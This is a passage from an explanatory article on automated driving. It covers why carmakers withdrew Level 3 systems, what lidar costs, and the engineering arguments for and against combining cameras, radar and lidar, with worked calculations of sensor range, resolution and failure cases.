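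The limits on the system's use help explain the weak demand. It worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. It did not work in road works, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3 °C. It cost €5,110 in Germany, according to BMWBlog. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in a suitable jam on each of 220 working days a year and kept the car for three years would have 220 hours to read, at about €23 an hour. Rain and cold would reduce those hours and raise the hourly cost.

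The Level 2 replacement costs €1,450 in the iX3 and, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026), allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h. The Level 3 system cost three and a half times as much and worked at less than half that speed, but it allowed the driver to look away from the road.

Mercedes-Benz had reached the same decision a little earlier. In the United States, DRIVE PILOT worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph and in clear daylight. Drivers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The new Level 2 system costs $3,950 for three years, or about $1,300 a year, and also works in cities.

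Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops that DRIVE PILOT had reached 95 km/h in Germany. This made it more useful than BMW's system, but Mercedes-Benz still dropped it, citing the state-by-state approval process in the United States and the system's value to customers. The company is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

InsideEVs and TechSpot both link DRIVE PILOT to Luminar, which would make Luminar's bankruptcy part of the explanation for Mercedes-Benz's decision. That link is probably a mistake, since the lidar in the cars Mercedes-Benz sold came from the French supplier Valeo. Supplier failure explains Volvo's decision well but Mercedes-Benz's poorly.

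Analysts disagree about how far to believe the carmakers. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that profitability was only part of the reason, and that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver. S&P Global Mobility expects Level 3 to remain a small, slow-growing niche until 2030, while advanced Level 2 becomes the mainstream. A combination of the two explanations is plausible, because the speed limits, the weather limits and the handover problem all arise from the maker having to guarantee the driving while the driver looks away, which is easiest in slow traffic on a dry day.

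### The price of the sensor and the cost of using it

Rivian's executive recalled that a lidar cost thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars several years ago. By December 2025 some of the latest units from the Chinese maker Hesai cost less than $200, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Feder, a fall of at least 90% from the lower old price and about 99% from the higher. These figures come from a buyer and an analyst, not from published price lists, and the units differ in range and resolution, so the comparison shows only the direction and rough size of the fall.

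Western carmakers cannot always buy the cheapest lidar. In 2024 the US Defense Department put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies, which Hesai contested in court. The listing doesn't bar carmakers from buying from Hesai, but it makes doing so politically riskier. Relying on a domestic supplier with few large customers is also risky, as Luminar's collapse showed. A car model stays in production for six or seven years and needs spare parts for longer, so a supplier's solvency can matter more than the part's price.

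A lidar also needs computing power. ArenaEV claims that the data from Luminar's sensor overwhelmed the EX90's first computer, and that the software was still hard to integrate after Volvo fitted a stronger one. The volume of data is unlikely to have been the problem, because a lidar produces far less than a car's cameras. Rivian's 11 cameras total 65 megapixels, according to Gizmodo, and at 30 images a second they would produce about 2 billion pixels a second. A lidar that scans a field of 120° by 25° ten times a second, in steps of 0.1° across and 0.2° down, produces 1.5 million points a second. Even if each point takes ten times as much memory as a pixel, the cameras send more than a hundred times as much data. The integration problem is more believable. Engineers have to write, train and test software that combines the lidar with everything else, and that work costs the same whether the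 company sells a thousand cars or a million.

The lidar's position also affects styling and repairs. BMW reshaped the 7 Series' grille to make room for the Level 3 sensors, and Volvo's lidar gave its cars a visible bump on the roof. In either position, a stone can crack the lidar or a workshop may have to realign it, at a price to the owner well above what the maker paid. Neither company mentioned styling or repairs when it explained its decision, so these are probably minor reasons.

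### How much cost explains

Cost alone no longer explains why an ordinary car has no lidar, as it could until a few years ago. The Chinese maker Leapmotor launched its B10 in 2025 with a lidar in versions that cost from about 120,000 yuan, or some $16,500, so makers of cars that cost two or three times as much can afford the sensor too. Still, at $200 per lidar, a company that sells a million cars a year would save $200 million annually by leaving it out.

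Cost explains the withdrawal of Level 3, but most of that cost comes from things other than lidar. Carscoops, citing a report in the trade press, lists the expensive parts of BMW's system as the lidar, the high-performance computer and the extra validation. BMW has not published what it paid for the lidar, but even €500 would be only a tenth of the option's price.

Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that its new sensors and central computer can carry over to a future Level 3 car, which will mainly need redundant steering, braking and power. A Level 3 car without lidar would need the same redundancy, driver checks and road validation as one with it. Leaving out lidar makes such a car somewhat cheaper, but would not have rescued BMW's business case.

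Whether a carmaker fits lidar often depends on whether the driver has to watch the road. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all fitted it to their Level 3 cars. GM sells Level 2 without lidar and adds it for the system that lets the driver look away, and Rivian is fitting it for the same purpose. Volvo dropped it from a car whose driver has to watch the road. Price alone can't explain this pattern, since the part costs the same at either level. These companies evidently believe that cameras and radar are enough while a person is checking them, but not when nobody is.

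Tesla does not share that belief. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the company plans to start selling the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, before the end of 2026. That car also relies on cameras and is meant for Level 4, so Tesla's choice cannot depend on an attentive driver. XPeng is also avoiding lidar. It won a licence in October to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

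Carmakers also have commercial reasons for their choices besides the price of lidar. Tesla has for years sold cars on the promise that their hardware would be enough for self-driving. If it added lidar now, owners of older cars would have a good argument for compensation, and Electrek already accuses it of delaying redress for those with its earlier computer. Volvo's payments, which are several times what Rivian pays for a lidar, give an idea of how much compensation could cost. GM and Rivian, for their part, both use lidar to distinguish their cars from Tesla's.

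Counting the carmakers that do and do not use lidar is a poor way to judge safety. The Level 3 cars with lidar came from a few cautious makers, sold in small numbers and drove mostly in slow traffic. No maker has sold a Level 3 car without lidar in Europe or North America, so there is no road record to compare them with.

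## The case for cameras, radar and lidar together

With no road record to go on, supporters of all three sensor types argue from engineering. Their case has four premises:

1. A driver who is not watching cannot make up for something the sensors miss.
2. Every type of sensor has conditions in which it fails.
3. Lidar measures distance, whereas a camera has to infer it.
4. A car with three types of sensor still has two when it loses one.

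Supporters of combining sensors conclude that a car whose driver may look away needs cameras, radar and lidar. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers largely agreed for nearly two decades that automated cars need several kinds of sensor, until Tesla broke with that view in 2016. Waymo is the most prominent defender of the multi-sensor approach today. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's taxis are Level 4 cars, so the company's experience only partly applies to Level 3.

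### Without an attentive driver

GM's engineering site describes eyes-off driving as "not dependent on continuous driver vigilance for safety". Mandi Damman, the chief engineer in charge, told GreenCars that the car therefore cannot count on an attentive human to respond to debris, sudden road works or a failed sensor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensors miss one hazard in a thousand and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 misses. At Level 2, one hazard in 100,000 gets past both. At Level 3, with the same sensors and a driver who is reading, one in a thousand gets past. A transition demand does not help, because the system will not issue one for an obstacle it has missed.

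Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, also thinks the choice of sensors depends on the driver's role. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he accepted that people drive with their eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching a human driver. For a car meant to be far safer than a human, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each extra nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times the effort of the one before, so a design that improves quickly at first can stall below the level it needs. The argument is plausible, but neither Electrek nor CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), which quotes Dolgov at length, reports a measured curve.

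Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that visibility was far better when Waymo trained its models with all three sensor types than when it removed one or more. This is the right kind of experiment because it tests the benefit of combining sensors directly, but Axios gives no figures, and the result applies to Waymo's sensors and software.

### How lidar measures distance

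A camera's estimate of distance can be badly wrong because a large object far away and a small object nearby can fill the same part of an image, as the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo explains. If software judges distance by height alone and mistakes a child 1.1 metres tall for an adult of 1.7 metres, it will place a child who is 150 metres away at 232 metres. Good software also uses other cues, such as the point where the feet touch the road, but the result is still an estimate.

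For a pulsed lidar, which times the echoes of laser flashes, the distance is

*R* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time until the echo arrives, and the 2 is there because the light travels out and back. An echo from 150 metres takes one millionth of a second, and a timing error of a billionth of a second shifts the result by 15 cm. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits lidar with "millimeter precision", while another post by Waymo (2026) mentions centimetre-scale accuracy. The second figure is easier to believe, and it is ample for a motorway.

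A frequency-modulated lidar shines continuously and sweeps the frequency of its light up and down. By the time an echo returns, the laser is emitting light at a different frequency. If the sweep covers 1 GHz in 10 microseconds, the laser's frequency changes by 100 MHz before an echo returns from 150 metres. That difference gives the distance. If the car is closing on the object at 130 km/h, the Doppler effect shifts the echo by about 47 MHz at a typical wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. The measured difference drops to 53 MHz on the upward sweep and rises to 147 MHz on the downward one. The average of the two gives the distance, and half the difference between them gives the closing speed.

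Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they work at night. Dolgov showed examples of people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a dark road, and of children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In each case the camera image was almost useless and the lidar image was clear. Waymo chose these cases, so they show that such situations occur but not how often. Sunlight adds noise at a pulsed lidar's detector and can shorten its range, so Dolgov's claim that active sensors work just as well when driving into a sunset is slightly overstated.

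### How many points land on an object

Lidar collects far fewer points than a camera collects pixels. At 0.08°, the coarser end of Hesai's published horizontal resolutions, neighbouring points are 21 cm apart at 150 metres. Assuming a vertical step of 0.1°, the rows are 26 cm apart. Dividing the area of an object's silhouette by 21 × 26 cm gives the average number of points that land on it per scan. The table treats each object as a rectangle, and the camera column assumes the 30° lens described earlier.

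| Object (width × height) | Lidar points at 150 m | Lidar points at 75 m | Camera pixels at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre lying flat (0.6 × 0.2 m) | 2 | 9 | about 280 |
| Child (0.3 × 1.1 m) | 6 | 24 | about 770 |
| Adult (0.5 × 1.7 m) | 16 | 62 | about 2,000 |
| Car from behind (1.8 × 1.5 m) | 49 | 197 | about 6,300 |

At 150 metres, the tyre is lower than the gap between two rows, so about one scan in four misses it. The other scans put about three points on it, all in one row. A car at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop at 5 m/s², which leaves 20 metres for the decision. At ten scans a second, the software gets five or six scans in that distance, with about a dozen points on the tyre. Black rubber may also reflect less than the 10% that Hesai assumes for its range figures. At 5%, a 230-metre range would shrink to about 163 metres, because the echo weakens with the square of the distance.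 At 150 metres, this lidar would be good at detecting people and vehicles but marginal for debris.

If there are enough lidar points, the software does not have to recognise an object to avoid it. A camera system might classify the overturned trailer with the pale roof as open road, but lidar would detect a surface standing across the lane and measure its distance. Discover's *Driverless Cars Still Have Blind Spots. How Can Experts Fix Them?* gives the example of a person 100 metres away beside a life-size poster of a person. The two look the same to a camera, but lidar can measure that the poster is flat. At the resolution in the table, about 35 points would land on the person.

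Accurate sensor data does not guarantee good driving decisions. In 2024 a Waymo taxi with all its sensors working hit a utility pole at low speed while pulling over. According to Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* (2025), the software misjudged how to respond to a pole that had no hard edge between it and the road.

### Backups or complements

Supporters of using three sensor types disagree about what the third one is for. Dolgov said that Waymo's sensor types are "not backups to each other". A separate neural network processes the data from each type, and the system merges the results into one picture. He said this picture is far better than any single sensor could provide.

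Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, criticises fusing data from all the sensors into one system in *True Redundancy*. It built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems in its product. If each system fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Mobileye therefore claims that it can validate each system with tens of thousands of hours of data, while a fused system would need hundreds of millions. The calculation would not hold if the failures were linked, for example if a snowstorm degraded both systems.

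Amnon Shashua of Mobileye also argues that a car with early-fused sensors must stop immediately when one system fails. Dolgov described a counterexample in which a branch caught on one of Waymo's taxis, the wipers could not remove it, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

In a Level 3 car, lidar helps most when the cameras fail, because it can still measure the road edge and provide a second distance measurement to check against the radar's.

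If the lidar fails instead, the car is left with cameras and radar, which rival designs rely on all the time. Supporters of lidar have to accept that these sensors are good enough for the roughly 19 seconds the car takes to stop. That is consistent with their case for lidar, because a risk that is acceptable for 19 seconds after a rare fault may be too high for every hour of driving.

### Fog, dirt and false echoes

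Simon Verghese, Waymo's director of sensors, said that dense fog can greatly reduce lidar's range while radar may continue to track vehicles ahead, Future Transport-News reports. Even in moderate fog with 300 metres of visibility, which many drivers would call mist, a lidar that can detect a dark object at 230 metres in clear air would detect it at only about 92 metres. This estimate combines the fog formula given earlier with the weakening of the echo over distance. In daylight, a camera would still record about 40% of the object's normal contrast at that distance. A daytime camera can outperform lidar in fog because light from the scene crosses the fog only once, while a lidar pulse crosses it twice.

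Spray from lorries weakens the lidar signal in the same way and adds echoes from the droplets. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so the software can ignore a faint early echo from a droplet and keep the later one from the vehicle behind it. Waymo says it redesigned its lidar to work better in heavy spray. Supporters also reply that radar still works in these conditions and that the car can slow down.

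Waymo uses an automated cleaning system with heating elements to deal with dirt on the lidar's window (Waymo, 2025). Keeping the window clean is easier for a taxi fleet with depots than for private owners, some of whom rarely wash their cars. The lidar in DRIVE PILOT was in the radiator grille, where it caught more spray than a camera behind the windscreen. A private car with lidar therefore has to detect a dirty sensor window and keep Level 3 off until someone cleans it.

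Moving parts in lidar are a smaller problem than they used to be. Early lidars spun the laser unit on the roof, whereas most current car lidars move only a small mirror and some have no moving parts. A stuck mirror is easy to detect because its position no longer matches the motor's commands. The failure makes the system less available, but it should not give the car false information.

False lidar echoes can make the car brake unnecessarily. A highly reflective road sign can return so much light that the lidar records points where there is no object, though Waymo says it has reduced this distortion. Steam from a manhole can also look like a solid obstacle, and Waymo (2021) explains that radar data helps its system work out that the car can drive through it. This works if the software gives radar enough weight. In a simple two-out-of-three vote, a camera and a lidar that both reported an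 obstacle would outvote the radar.

That example points to a weakness in the premise that a car with three sensor types always has two left when one fails. Cameras and lidar both depend on light. Lidar supplies its own, so it works in the dark and mostly copes with glare, and Verghese reports that it may detect objects in a dust storm that blocks a camera's view. But fog droplets are much larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar's infrared, so they scatter the two about equally. In dense fog, a car with all three types may have only radar left, just as a car with only cameras and radar would. The premise is sound for a loose connector or a cracked lens, but much weaker for weather, which can impair cameras and lidar together.

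### Useful or indispensable

Many supporters of using all three sensor types claim only that lidar is useful. A Rivian executive told Fortune that cameras are the "main workhorse" and that radar and lidar are critical for rare cases. In an interview quoted by ACDC, a member of an owners' forum, Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, described lidar and radar as cheap, quick ways to make up for cameras' weaknesses "until cameras can become meaningfully better". He said radar handles fog, rain and snow, and lidar adds range, about 900 feet (274 metres). Damman of GM calls for backups in steering, braking, computing and power as well as sensing, so for GM lidar is one layer of the safety case. Thirumalai, Waymo's software chief, told Fortune in 2025 that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net".

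Mercedes-Benz made the stronger claim that eyes-off driving is unsafe without lidar. Mercedes-Benz's *The front runner in automated driving and safety technologies* (2022) lists lidar among the sensors the company considers "indispensable for safe conditionally automated driving". Markus Schäfer, then the company's technology chief, called lidar, alongside radar and cameras, "particularly indispensable" in a statement reproduced by AI Online (2022). The company's system was then limited to 60 km/h, a speed at which lidar's long range matters least. The list of indispensable equipment also includes microphones and a rear-window camera, which suggests that it describes what Mercedes-Benz's design needed rather than a minimum for every maker.

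Waymo now also argues strongly against relying on cameras alone, though its claim is about Level 4. In its lessons from 200 million miles, it calls multimodal sensors "indispensable" and presents the data as clear. Waymo drove those miles with all three sensor types, detailed maps and an independent check on every planned path, so its good crash record cannot show how much the lidar contributed. Missy Cummings, in her lecture slides *Are we there yet?*, likewise calls "vision-only" self-driving a non-starter. Neither argument rules out combining cameras with a good imaging radar, without lidar.

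According to *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026), a bill before the state's legislature in July would require driverless cars to have cameras and two other kinds of sensor, in practice radar and lidar. Such a rule needs a reason to require three kinds of sensor and not more. The founder of Starsky Robotics, an automated trucking company, described in IEEE Spectrum an investor who refused to meet him because vehicles "had to use all available sensors". By the investor's standard, a car without a thermal camera would also be unsafe.

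To show that lidar is necessary at Level 3, its supporters need to identify hazards that cameras and radar both miss and that lidar detects in time. A person walking across an unlit motorway is a good candidate. The camera gets little light, and the Doppler effect helps radar least with someone crossing the road. The lidar in the table would put about 16 points on that person at 150 metres. Measurements are needed to establish how often a modern radar would miss the same person.

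## The case for cameras and radar without lidar

People who would leave lidar out argue that radar is the better partner for a camera, and that two well-matched sensor types are enough. Their argument starts from radar's longer wavelength. Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidar use, but radar's 4 mm waves pass through it because the droplets are only about a hundredth of a millimetre across. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the formula given earlier puts a lidar's echo from an object 150 metres away at about fifteen billionths of its strength in clear air. Such fog holds about half a gram of water per cubic metre, which weakens a 77 GHz radar's echo from the same object by roughly a tenth.

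Low sun and darkness impair cameras but not radar, so the same conditions seldom disable both. Heavy rain is a partial exception, because raindrops a millimetre or two across weaken the radar signal. Supporters of designs without lidar add that radar measures speed directly, and that imaging radar now provides the height information and detail that older radar lacked.

### Who makes the claim, and for which level

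Radar suppliers make the diversity argument most confidently. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye says its imaging radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the camera system and costs much less than lidar. But Mobileye (2023) proposed imaging radar as an alternative to lidar for hands-free driver assistance, which is Level 2. For eyes-off driving, it claims only that good radar reduces the number of lidars.

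Its product range follows that approach. The figures below come from the annual report, from Mobileye's *Hands-off/eyes-off autonomy and what it means for automakers* (2025) and, for the robotaxi, from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*.

| Mobileye system | Level | Cameras | Radars | Lidars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround ADAS | 2 | up to 6 | up to 5 | none |
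| SuperVision | 2 | 11 | optional | none |
| Chauffeur (in development) | 3 | 11 | imaging radars all round | 1, at the front |
| Volkswagen ID. Buzz robotaxi | 4 | 13 | 5 imaging radars | 9 |

Surround ADAS and Chauffeur are both meant for motorways at up to 130 km/h. Chauffeur, the Level 3 product, adds a lidar, more cameras and better radar so that the driver doesn't have to watch the road.

Several carmakers have ordered imaging radar for Level 3. Mobileye (2025) announced that an unnamed global carmaker would use its radar for eyes-off driving at motorway speeds from 2028, but did not say whether the car will also have a lidar. *Hirain, Arbe land imaging radar contract for level 3 driving* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the two suppliers won a similar contract covering several brands of one group. *Valeo secures radar tech contract with North American OEM* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the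 French supplier's contract covers functions from entry level up to Level 3. These orders show that carmakers want good radar in Level 3 cars, but not that they have decided against lidar.

The plainest claim that cameras and radar suffice at Level 3 comes from a much weaker source, a self-published column by the Chinese motoring writer 汽车显微镜 (2026), *新国标对L3和L4级自动驾驶车辆分别提出了哪些硬件冗余要求*. The writer argues that a Level 3 car must stay safe for about ten seconds after losing a sensor, and that two sensor types working on different principles are the cheapest way to do this. A Level 4 car has no driver to call on, so it needs a third type in case a fault and a rainstorm coincide. The reasoning is coherent, but the writer gives no test data. XPeng vice president Yu Tao told Gasgoo that China's safety requirements for automated driving do not mention lidar, but that does not show that cars without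 it are safe.

No company named here has publicly presented evidence that its Level 3 car is safe with only cameras and radar, so the case for omitting lidar depends on what radar can do.

### How a radar finds distance, speed and angle

A car radar works like a frequency-modulated lidar, but with radio waves. It raises its frequency at a steady rate in a sweep called a chirp, then drops back and starts again. *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that turn the echoes into a picture.

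The echo's travel time *t* gives the distance, just as it does for lidar. It comes from the difference in frequency between the echo and the signal that the radar is sending when the echo arrives:

*t* = Δ*f* / *S*

where Δ*f* is the frequency difference and *S* is the rate at which the frequency rises. With a chirp that climbs 300 MHz in 20 microseconds, an echo from 150 metres differs from the outgoing signal by 15 MHz. The width of the sweep determines how finely the radar separates objects in distance. The limit is the speed of light divided by twice the sweep, which is half a metre here.

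Speed comes from comparing successive chirps. At 130 km/h, a car gets 0.72 mm closer to a stationary object in 20 microseconds, so the echo's path shortens by 1.44 mm. That is more than a third of a wavelength, and it shifts the phase of the echo, meaning its position in the wave's cycle, by about 133°. The speed is

*v* = λΔφ / (4π*T*)

where Δφ is the phase shift, λ the wavelength and *T* the time between chirps. Over a thousand chirps, which take 20 milliseconds, the radar can separate two objects at the same distance if their closing speeds differ by 0.35 km/h. A camera needs several images to estimate what the radar measures in one burst.

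Angle is harder. The radar has a row of receiving antennas, usually half a wavelength apart. An echo from straight ahead reaches all of them at once, while an echo from the side reaches one end of the row slightly earlier, and the phase differences along the row reveal the direction. For a source 1° off centre, neighbouring antennas differ by only about 3° of phase, which noise can swamp. Across 128 antennas the difference adds up to more than a full cycle. The smallest angle that an array can resolve is therefore roughly

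θ ≈ λ / *D*

in radians, where *D* is the width of the array. At the end, the software compares each cell of the resulting map with its neighbours and keeps only the cells that stand out. The points that survive are the radar's picture of the road.

### What imaging radar changes

Older car radars had antennas spread sideways and almost none stacked vertically, so they measured direction but not height. Imaging radars spread their antennas both ways. An array's height limits its vertical resolution just as its width limits its horizontal resolution. The array in *3D Super-Resolution Imaging Method for Distributed Millimeter-wave Automotive Radar System* (2022) is 42 cm wide and resolves about 0.5° horizontally, but it has only nine antennas vertically and resolves 12° in that direction.

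At 150 metres, a 0.5° beam covers 2 × 150 × tan(0.25°) = 1.3 metres, which is less than the width of a car. A 12° beam covers more than 31 metres. The table applies the formula to other resolutions, at a wavelength of 3.9 mm.

| Angular resolution | Array size needed | Width or height covered at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| 12° | 2 cm | 31 m |
| 1.7° | 13 cm | 4.5 m |
| 1.0° | 22 cm | 2.6 m |
| 0.5° | 45 cm | 1.3 m |
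| 0.05° | 4.5 m | 13 cm |

The last row shows the resolution of a good lidar. A radar at this wavelength would have to be more than twice as wide as the car to match it in a single measurement, and better chips do not remove that limit.

Radar designers can build a large array from few antennas. If each transmitting antenna sends a distinguishable signal, every pair of transmitter and receiver acts as a separate antenna, so 80 antennas (32 transmitting and 48 receiving) act as 1,536. Mobileye's radar has more than 1,500 of these virtual channels and resolves angles smaller than 0.5°, though the company gives no separate figure for vertical resolution. The channels have to cover both the horizontal and vertical directions. At half-wavelength spacing, a row that resolves 0.5° horizontally takes about 230 channels, so 1,500 would fill six or seven rows, and seven rows resolve only about 16°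 vertically. Designers therefore space the antennas more widely and irregularly, which produces stronger sidelobes, faint copies of a strong echo that appear in the wrong direction.

Sidelobes, the fainter copies of a radar echo, matter because a lorry reflects far more than a tyre, so its copies can hide the tyre's echo. Mobileye says its radar's sidelobes are a ten-thousandth as strong as the main echo. If a lorry reflects ten thousand times as strongly as a tyre at the same distance, its copies are about as strong as the tyre's echo. The company also says the radar has a dynamic range of 100 dB (ten billion to one), against 60 dB (a million to one) for other car radars, which helps it register a weak echo beside a strong one.

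Software can further sharpen the radar image by combining echoes collected as the car moves, which imitates a longer antenna. However, *3D high-resolution imaging algorithm using 1D MIMO array for autonomous driving application* (2024) notes that one such approach improves resolution only in a limited region. The method also helps least straight ahead, where the view changes little as the car advances.

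Other methods use lidar during development and leave it out of the customer's car. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, review systems that are trained on matched lidar and radar recordings and then run on radar alone. One of them produces six to ten times as many points as the radar measured, which is a good answer to the objection that radar data is too sparse. The approach also suits a carmaker that can afford lidar on a hundred test cars but not on a million sold ones. But the extra points are inferences about what probably lies between the echoes. Software that has learned the usual shape of a road can fill in an empty lane where there is an unusual object, so Wu and colleagues want tests to separate measured space from inferred space.

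### Why a bridge looks like a stopped car

The oldest complaint against radar is that cars equipped with it drive into stationary vehicles. The radar usually detects these vehicles, but the difficulty is that it also detects all other stationary objects.

When a car drives at 130 km/h, every stationary object straight ahead approaches it at 130 km/h, whether it is a stopped car, a bridge, a sign gantry or a manhole cover. Speed is the quantity radar measures best, but it cannot distinguish these objects. The radars in early adaptive cruise control were too coarse to separate them by direction, so the designers chose to ignore anything that was not moving, as *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) recounts. On a motorway this was reasonable for a system with an attentive driver, because almost all the stationary echoes came from harmless objects and braking for each would have been dangerous.

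Some later systems kept this policy. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, in the manual for a 2022 Ram pickup, warns that the cruise control will not react if the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. More recent Level 2 cars also use cameras to classify stationary objects, but Fords still hit stationary vehicles in the two fatal crashes described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. A system that reacts to more stationary echoes risks braking when nothing is in the way, an error called phantom braking. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) traces some of these events to overhead structures. It also reports that guard rails and concrete barriers cause false detections that persist over several measurements, so the software cannot dismiss them as momentary noise.

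Measuring height largely solves the bridge problem. If the underside of a bridge is 5 metres above the road and the back of a stopped car reflects from about 1 metre, the 4 metres between them span 1.5° at 150 metres. An array with 12° of vertical resolution can separate the two only from 19 metres away, which is far too late. With 2° it can do so from 115 metres, and with 1° from about 230. A coarser array is enough for a bridge with nothing under it, because a radar can place a single object more precisely than it can separate two. The hard case is a car stopped under the bridge, at the same distance and closing speed. AEE Mobility's *Mobileye* lists this case among those the company's radar can handle.

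Even a radar without stacked antennas can get some height information from the road surface. Part of the signal bounces off the asphalt and alternately reinforces and cancels the direct echo as the car approaches. The echo fluctuates faster for higher objects, and *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) uses this to estimate their height. With a radar half a metre above the road, the echo from a bridge at 5 metres would fade in and out about four times as the car closes from 150 to 100 metres, and the echo from a reflector at 0.7 metres less than once. The tests used a metal corner reflector, an ideal target, at heights of up to 2.5 metres. The method also needs 50 metres of road, or 1.4 seconds at 130 km/h, to produce an estimate.

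Low objects are harder for radar to identify. A box 15 cm high at 150 metres rises less than 0.06° above the road, so a radar that resolves half a degree cannot distinguish it from a manhole cover by height alone. Earlier research also left low objects at long range uncovered. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) lists methods that work at long range for objects taller than one to three metres, and others that work for parking. Mobileye nevertheless says its radar can detect a tyre near a guard rail "at a far distance" and potential hazards at up to 230 metres. Detecting a tyre is easier than deciding whether to brake for it, and the company's announcement includes no rates of missed or false detections. So imaging radar largely removes the old confusion between bridges and cars, but identifying debris still depends mostly on the camera.

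### When low sun blinds the cameras

Glare rarely disables all of a car's cameras. Mobileye's SuperVision has eleven, and several point sideways or backwards, so they keep recording the lane markings beside and behind the car when the sun dazzles the front ones. The car can work out its position in the lane from these images and get the shape of the road ahead from a digital map. A computer fault is more serious. Mobileye's Level 3 design processes camera images on one circuit board and radar and lidar data on another, so if the camera board failed in a version without lidar, the car would have to drive on radar alone.

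Without the lane lines, the car can follow a vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle stays on the motorway. It can also estimate the road's edge from guard rails, though Wu and colleagues say radar-only detection of road boundaries is at an early stage.

A car can also find its position by matching radar echoes against a stored radar map. *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020) reports accuracy to within half a metre with older radars. A car 2 metres wide in a lane of 3.75 metres has 87 cm to spare on each side, so an error of 50 cm keeps it inside the lines, though not comfortably. The experiment took place in a city, where buildings serve as landmarks, and a motorway through open fields has no such landmarks. The experimenters also discarded every echo from beyond 50 metres because most of them were clutter.

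If its cameras fail, the car may have to travel 524 metres before it stops, and it must correct its heading along the way. An uncorrected error of a tenth of a degree at the moment of failure would leave it 91 cm to one side, with its wheels on the line.

The car also needs to know where its lane goes to recognise stopped cars. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the point straight ahead of the car at 150 metres is 11 metres outside its lane, among the barriers and signs. A stationary echo from there is harmless, but one from 11 metres to the side may be a broken-down car in the lane. A radar with narrow beams locates both well, but the car can tell which one matters only if it knows how the road bends. Losing the cameras therefore makes stationary objects harder to deal with, unless the map and the car's position on it are reliable. A person walking across the road is harder still,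 since someone at a normal walking pace takes nearly a second to cross a 1.3-metre beam.

Wu and colleagues point out that a missing radar echo does not mean the space is free, because some surfaces deflect the signal away from the car and the software discards weak echoes. Critics of lidar-free designs emphasize this limitation. In *Lidar vs. HD Radar*, Valeo's research and innovation director, Bradaï (2025), credits lidar with detecting free space directly and lists low resolution and trouble separating objects as radar's weaknesses. Valeo sells both sensors and so gains if carmakers buy both, but its engineers also have no reason to understate their own radar's abilities.

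Supporters reply, with good reason, that the car needs to rely on radar alone only for seconds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a stationary obstacle in its lane once every 100,000 km. The chance of meeting one in the 524 metres after a camera fault is about 5 in a million. If the cameras fail once in 1,000 hours and the radar misses every such obstacle, the car hits one about 5 times in a billion hours. Bradaï gives a target rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for failing to detect lost cargo, more than thirty times higher.

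The reply works for rare faults but much less well for glare. Someone who commutes westwards in winter may drive into a low sun every evening. If glare disables the cameras once in ten hours of driving, the same calculation gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the target. To meet the target, the radar would have to detect at least two in three obstacles. A maker can avoid this by keeping the system off when the sun is low and straight ahead, but the feature would then be unavailable for part of many journeys home.

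### When the radar fails

Losing the radar is easier to handle than losing the cameras. The cameras can still detect lane lines and recognise a stopped car as a car, but the system loses its direct measurement of distance and speed.

A camera can estimate distance from the point where an object touches the road. From a height of 1.4 metres, the road surface 150 metres away is 0.53° below the horizon. If the car's nose dips or rises by 0.05° and the software doesn't detect it, the estimate becomes 137 or 165 metres, an error of around 10%. Emergency braking can work without the distance, because software can calculate the time to impact from how fast the obstacle's image grows. Through the 30° lens, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide covers about 88 pixels at 150 metres. If the camera approaches at 130 km/h, the car covers 100 pixels half a second later, a change that software can easily measure.

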